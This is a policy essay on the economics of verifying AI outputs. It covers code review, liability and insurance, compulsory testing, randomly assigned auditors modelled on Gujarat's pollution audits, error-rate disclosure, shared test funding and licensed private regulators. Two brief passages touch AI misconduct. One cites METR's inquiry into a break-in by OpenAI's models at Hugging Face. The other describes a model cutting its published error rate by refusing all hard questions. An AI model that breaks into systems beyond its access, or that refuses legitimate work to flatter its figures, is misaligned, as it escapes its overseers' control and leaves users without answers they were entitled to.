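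*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human code review is already not worth the time it takes. Developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it, while AI finds a growing share of the bugs that people used to catch. But in a test by Yang, He and colleagues, combining human and AI reviews would have caught 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 71.9% for the best AI alone.

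Whether the extra ten points are worth paying for depends on the cost of a bug. If one change in twenty has a bug, human reviews of 1,000 changes would find about five bugs that the AI missed. At half an hour per review and $75 an hour, each of those bugs would cost about $7,500 to find. A bank might pay that for its payment system, but the maker of a free game probably wouldn't. The ten points are also uncertain, because human reviewers had already caught about half the bugs in the test.

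### What a proof can't settle

Computer-checked proofs avoid shared blind spots in reasoning, because a program such as Lean checks every step by fixed rules. But a proof shows only that a statement follows from its assumptions.

Suppose an AI writes a program that calculates a drug dose from a patient's weight and kidney function. A proof can show that the program follows its formula for every possible patient, which testing can't do. But the proof can't show that the formula gives a safe dose. For that, somebody has to give the drug to patients and measure what happens. If the formula came from a mistaken article, the proof would still be valid, and the program would calculate wrong doses.

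The same gap can exist inside a computer system. CrowdStrike's automatic checker approved the faulty file because it relied on a mistaken assumption, and a proof based on that assumption would also have missed the fault.

Catalini and colleagues contrast outputs that are easy to verify with new products that people used before they could check them, such as thalidomide and the CDOs sold before the 2008 crisis. They count both mathematical proofs and AI predictions of how proteins fold as easy to verify. The protein predictions fit less well, because confirming one takes an experiment, like the binding tests described earlier.

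AI can shorten the wait for slow results where a simulation or a surrogate endpoint reliably predicts them. It can also help researchers choose which experiments to run, so they may need fewer. But a trial that measures five-year survival still takes at least five years.

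## Policies that could raise spending on checks

Cheaper checks help only if somebody has a reason to buy them. Governments can create that reason or pay for the checks themselves. Governments have tried few of the following six policies on AI, so most of the evidence comes from other industries or from theoretical models.

### Stricter liability with compulsory insurance

Firms check AI outputs too little when other people bear the harm from errors, or when the firm could not afford to pay for the harm. Strict liability would make the firm pay, and compulsory insurance would ensure that victims could collect.

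The earlier firm, whose unchecked AI has a 4% chance each year of causing a $50 million accident, spends about $138,600 on checks when it has $10 million in assets and no insurance. Suppose the law requires it to insure the full $50 million, and the insurer charges the expected loss, which is $2 million a year if the firm doesn't check. If the insurer lowers the premium as the firm checks more, the firm spends about $299,600, the social optimum, and its premium falls to $100,000. But if the insurer can't tell how much the firm checks, checking doesn't lower the premium, so the firm has no financial reason to check and may do less than it did without insurance.

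The closest precedent for AI insurance is cyber insurance, and researchers disagree about whether it made customers more secure. Heavier penalties can also backfire, as they did when rating agencies facing legal liability issued lower but less informative ratings. Insurers need clear liability rules before they can set a price, as Hadfield and Freedman point out in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, so compulsory insurance can't replace liability reform. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends two smaller steps for governments: deciding quickly whether insurers may exclude AI, and requiring AI companies that sell to government to carry explicit cover for AI risks.

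The EU's new strict liability rules for defective products don't require developers to buy insurance. Britain and some American states combine liability with insurance for self-driving cars. A 2018 British law makes the insurer compensate the victims when a car causes an accident while driving itself, and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault. California makes companies that test self-driving cars on public roads prove they can pay $5 million in damages. Neither country has a similar rule for AI answers or advice.

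### Required testing before release

A developer that loses sales by waiting has little reason to run tests that mostly protect other people. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer that chooses how novel to make its product. A more novel product is more useful, but its harm to society is harder to predict. In the first of two periods, the developer either releases the product to everyone or tries it on a small group. Either way, everyone knows the true harm by the second period, when the developer can withdraw the product.

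Suppose 99 households would pay a total of 100 for the product, and any harm falls equally on them and the developer. If the total harm is 500, people would be better off without the product. But the developer collects 100 and bears only 5 of the harm, so it keeps selling. Withdrawal is best for society once the harm exceeds 100, but the developer withdraws only once it exceeds 10,000. In symbols, selling is worthwhile when:

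- for the developer: u ≥ φ²
- for society: u ≥ (N + 1)φ²

Here u is the total benefit, φ² is the harm to each person on the same scale, and N is the number of households. The same gap affects testing because the developer tests first only if its own expected harm exceeds the benefit.

Making the developer pay for all the harm closes the gap, unless there is a limit on what it can pay. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the product does 2,000 of harm to households. The expected harm is 200, twice the benefit, so the product should be tested before release. But if the developer can lose at most its revenue of 100, it expects to pay only 10 and to suffer about 2 of harm itself, so it expects to gain 88 by releasing the product without testing it. If a test revealed the harm, the developer would withdraw the product, because paying for the harm would take all the revenue.

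Guerreiro and colleagues find that compulsory testing and limited liability each make up for what the other lacks:

| | No liability | Liability up to revenue | Full liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer decides whether to test | Product too risky, too few tests, harmful products stay on sale | Product too risky, too few tests, harmful products withdrawn | Best outcome |
| Testing compulsory | Product too risky, harmful products stay on sale | Best outcome if testing is worth the delay | Best outcome if testing is worth the delay |

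A regulator that only approves or rejects finished products doesn't stop developers from building ones that are too risky. Testing also makes it possible to withdraw bad products, so society may want developers to attempt more novel products than they would without regulation.

The model assumes that a small trial reveals all the harm and that its only drawback is delay. A trial might reveal that a chatbot gives wrong tax answers, but not how a medical tool affects survival over five years. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have also become less confident in liability. In *Regulating artificial intelligence* (2026), they conclude that charging developers for harm is not enough because people disagree about the risks and a regulator can't observe what a developer expects. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a supervised trial, called a sandbox, and then use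 the results to allow or withdraw the product.

The EU's AI Act will require testing for uses it treats as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and assisting in surgery. Most chatbot answers fall outside this group. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates to July 27, 2026, postponed them:

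- Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).
- Rules for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety laws apply from August 2, 2028.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers how a company manages quality. Each member state should have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2027.

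The Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test for large-scale risks. Britain has no general testing requirement, and its AI Security Institute depends on developers' cooperation. The United States has no general federal requirement either, only rules for particular products such as medical devices.

### Auditors the seller doesn't choose

When a company picks and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in Gujarat, India. The state required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. The factories hired the auditors, who visited three times for each audit to measure air and water pollution.

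An honest audit of a typical textile factory cost about $800 to carry out, but factories paid about $480 on average, and reportedly as little as $200 for some reports. At those prices, many auditors probably took only some of the readings, or none.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system that ran for two years:

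- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A common pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

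The other factories kept the old system. Toward the end of the second year, engineers repeated readings at some of these factories too, which showed how often their auditors had been wrong:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

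Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of readings of particles in chimney smoke were over the limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories in the new one, so better incentives changed what the same firms reported.

The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the largest cuts came from the dirtiest factories, for which Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The result depends partly on a few extreme readings at factories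 under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped such readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Because the four changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay mattered. Penalties probably mattered too, since the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories in the year before the study.

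Gujarat adopted the reforms statewide in 2015, with software that assigns the auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that India's national audit rules now also provide for random assignment. But Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and poor transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

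A regulator could copy this system for AI by charging developers a fee, assigning evaluators at random and paying a second group to repeat a fifth of the tests. It would work best for questions with a clear answer, such as how often a legal assistant invents cases. No instrument measures the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, so two evaluators could disagree about it even if both were careful. Few organizations have the skills for this work, and developers may not want to share secrets with an evaluator they didn't choose.

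A common pool could still pay for expensive investigations. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's inquiry into the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of AI computing, on credits that OpenAI paid for.

The EU's AI Act lets makers choose their outside assessor in the few cases where they need one. Britain's AI Security Institute is tax-funded but depends on developers for access. California will set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bar anyone not on it from doing certain audits, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A register doesn't by itself stop a company from picking the most lenient auditor on it.

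### Published error rates and incident reports

Publishing error rates is meant to help buyers who can't judge accuracy for themselves. It works only if everyone counts errors the same way and also publishes the number of outputs. Suppose one service reports 200 errors in a million answers and another reports 20 in 10,000. The second reports fewer errors, but its error rate is ten times as high.

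Incident reports can also discourage checking, because a company can report only the errors it finds. If two services make the same number of errors, but one finds 90% of them and the other finds 10%, the more careful service reports nine times as many. Customers may then avoid it, which gives both companies a reason to check less.

Since 2017, the regulator in Maharashtra, another Indian state, has rated large factories from one to five stars and published the ratings. According to J-PAL, factories with public ratings in a pilot were more likely to receive a legal notice from the regulator. This shows that publishing ratings can prompt officials to act, but not that it made factories cleaner or that customers cared. The comparison with AI is also limited because the ratings use the government's own measurements, whereas AI developers usually test their own systems.

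A developer can lower its published error rate without improving its answers. Suppose a model gets 1% of 900 easy questions wrong and 30% of 100 hard ones, for an overall error rate of 3.9%. If it refuses all the hard questions, the rate falls to 1%. Users avoid 30 wrong answers but lose 70 correct ones, and the easy answers are no more reliable. Publishing the refusal rate as well would expose this.

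Under the EU's AI Act, makers of high-risk systems will have to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions and report serious incidents. In the United States, California's 2025 law on large AI developers requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, listed as enacted in Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), sets a 72-hour limit and takes effect in January 2027. Both state laws concern disasters and near misses, so a developer wouldn't have to report a wrong answer to a tax question. British government departments publish descriptions of the algorithms they use, but private companies have no general duty to publish error rates.

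### Public funding of shared tests

When one test would help many firms, like the 50 accounting firms in the earlier example, each has a reason to wait for another to pay for it. A government can pay for the test once and publish the result.

Public money could pay for test questions with verified answers, better ways to measure errors, and repeats of studies that relied on AI. Suppose a model gets about 5% of tax questions wrong. Measuring that rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 checked answers. At $20 each, they cost roughly $36,500, or $730 per firm if 50 firms use the results. If each firm ran the test separately, the total cost would be $1.8 million.

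The best evidence for publicly funding shared tests comes from medicine, where the Framingham study gave many companies a quicker way to test heart drugs. No comparable study has measured the effect of shared AI tests. Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) conclude that regulators would need to invest heavily in expertise and computing to measure AI's harms, so even compulsory testing and liability may depend on public funding.

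Paying for shared tests also avoids the weakness of subsidies in Pinter's model, where a firm could take the money and keep all of its AI capacity.

Published test questions can become useless once developers train their models on them. A public body could keep most of the questions secret and replace them regularly, but it would then have to run the tests itself. It might also pay for tests that companies would have bought anyway, or keep funding a test after it has become too easy for current models.

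Britain has gone furthest in funding tests of advanced AI. Its AI Security Institute evaluates models and releases free software for running evaluations. In the United States, a center at the standards agency NIST tests AI models. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to encourage better benchmarks and measurement methods. These efforts concentrate on advanced models and serious risks, and leave many everyday questions, such as which chatbot handles a new tax rule best, to the market.

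### Licensed private regulators

Governments often lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and companies that write their own rules answer to nobody else. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. A regulator that oversees banks, for example, might build software that continually samples and checks a bank's AI decisions.

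Companies may choose the most lenient private regulator. If leniency would earn a regulator an extra $3 million a year, and getting caught by the government would cost it a license worth $20 million, leniency is profitable unless the government has at least a 15% chance of catching it each year. The government may be able to catch leniency that often when errors are frequent, such as when a bank approves fraudulent payments. This is much harder for rare disasters, because a lenient regulator could have a perfect record for years.

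Hadfield and Clark's proposal has not been tested directly in AI. An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019), discusses the risk of collusion and draws warnings from credit ratings and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. American officials had let Boeing's staff do much of that aircraft's safety certification. Clark and Hadfield see more hopeful examples in private certification of medical devices and in Britain's legal profession, where approved bodies regulate lawyers under public oversight. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

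American states have begun to try a weaker version, using independent verification organizations:

- **Virginia** ordered a study of the idea in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for these laws.
- **Connecticut** will approve up to five organizations in a pilot. Companies that pass can use the result as evidence in civil lawsuits, Fathom reports, and a university institute will evaluate the program.
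- **California** passed a law in September 2026 that sets criteria for these organizations. Stan expects the state to certify the first ones by 2028.

Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes California's scheme as voluntary, which means a developer that expects to fail the checks can stay out. Hadfield and Clark want to make buying regulation compulsory.

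States can encourage developers to get verified by offering legal protection, but this could weaken liability. A bill in Ohio would let courts presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to Hadfield and Freedman. (Freedman runs Fathom.) If a developer expected to pay $10 million a year in damages and a $1 million certificate would halve that, the certificate would save it a net $4 million, even if the verifier found nothing to fix. If the verifier is lenient, victims lose compensation and the developer has less reason to check.

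The EU has no equivalent for AI, though private bodies assess some products under EU safety laws. Britain has encouraged a market in AI assurance but doesn't require companies to buy it.

### The case against intervening

A rule that forces every firm to check more may cost more than it saves. In the earlier worked example, a firm that bears 90% of the harm from its errors leaves an avoidable cost of less than $600 a year. If compliance costs the firm $10,000, the rule costs more than it could save. A firm that bears only 20% of the harm leaves an avoidable cost of $239,000, so the same rule could easily be worthwhile.

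Delaying a new model's release for testing can also increase errors. Suppose a service answers a million questions a month, and a new model would cut its error rate from 8% to 4%. Three months of compulsory testing before release would leave users with 120,000 extra wrong answers. To be worthwhile, the tests would have to prevent more harm than those answers cause. Peltzman made the same argument about drugs, and it is stronger when each new model is more accurate than the last.

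Large firms can absorb fixed costs more easily than small ones. A $500,000 compliance program takes 10% of a start-up's $5 million revenue, but 0.01% of a large developer's $5 billion. If the start-up leaves the market, customers have fewer alternatives when a large developer gets careless. Different rules in each state add to the cost of compliance. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's new laws partly for this reason, according to Xinhua.

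Paperwork may also replace tests, because it is easier for an inspector to confirm that a company has a policy than to find out how often its AI is wrong. The audits covered by California's new laws examine a company's internal controls, processes or systems. Europe's first finished standard for high-risk AI covers quality management. Good procedures may lead to better checks, but a company can follow them perfectly and still sell an inaccurate model.

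In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo argues that the EU's rules demand too much of high-risk systems and that postponing the rules didn't fix them, calling the changes more cosmetic than real. But the delay gives standards bodies time to define useful tests and governments time to see which harms the market fails to control.

Markets may still be developing ways to check AI. The number of court decisions about material invented by AI fell during 2026. Cyber insurance, by comparison, took about 20 years to become mainstream. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that insurance, auditing and buyers' own investigations can make AI safer without slowing its growth. It cites a forecast that the market for reducing AI risks will reach $276 billion by 2030, but the forecast doesn't show how much of that would be spent on testing AI outputs against reality.

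Customers can learn from errors that they notice and that harm them, but they have much less reason to learn from errors that harm strangers, so waiting for the market to respond is riskier when others bear the harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats compulsory audits as a hedge against weak market pressure, but acknowledges that they could burden innovators without making AI much safer. Pilots such as Connecticut's can test for these effects before a government makes them permanent, provided that somebody measures errors and harm as well as the number of certificates.

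The following table matches each cause of underinvestment to the policy that addresses it most directly:

| Cause | Policy | Main way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Other people bear the harm | Strict liability | Victims don't notice the error or can't prove it |
| The firm couldn't pay for the harm | Compulsory insurance | The insurer can't see how much the firm checks |
| Waiting to test costs sales | Required testing, combined with liability | Harm appears only after the test, or delay costs more than it saves |
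| The seller chooses and pays the checker | Random assignment, a common pool and repeat checks | Nobody can measure the right answer, or too few evaluators are competent |
| Buyers can't see accuracy | Published error rates and incident reports | Developers avoid hard questions or stop looking for errors |
| One test would help many firms | Public funding of shared tests | Developers train on the questions, or the tests go out of date |
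| Governments lack technical knowledge | Licensed private regulators | Companies choose the mildest one |
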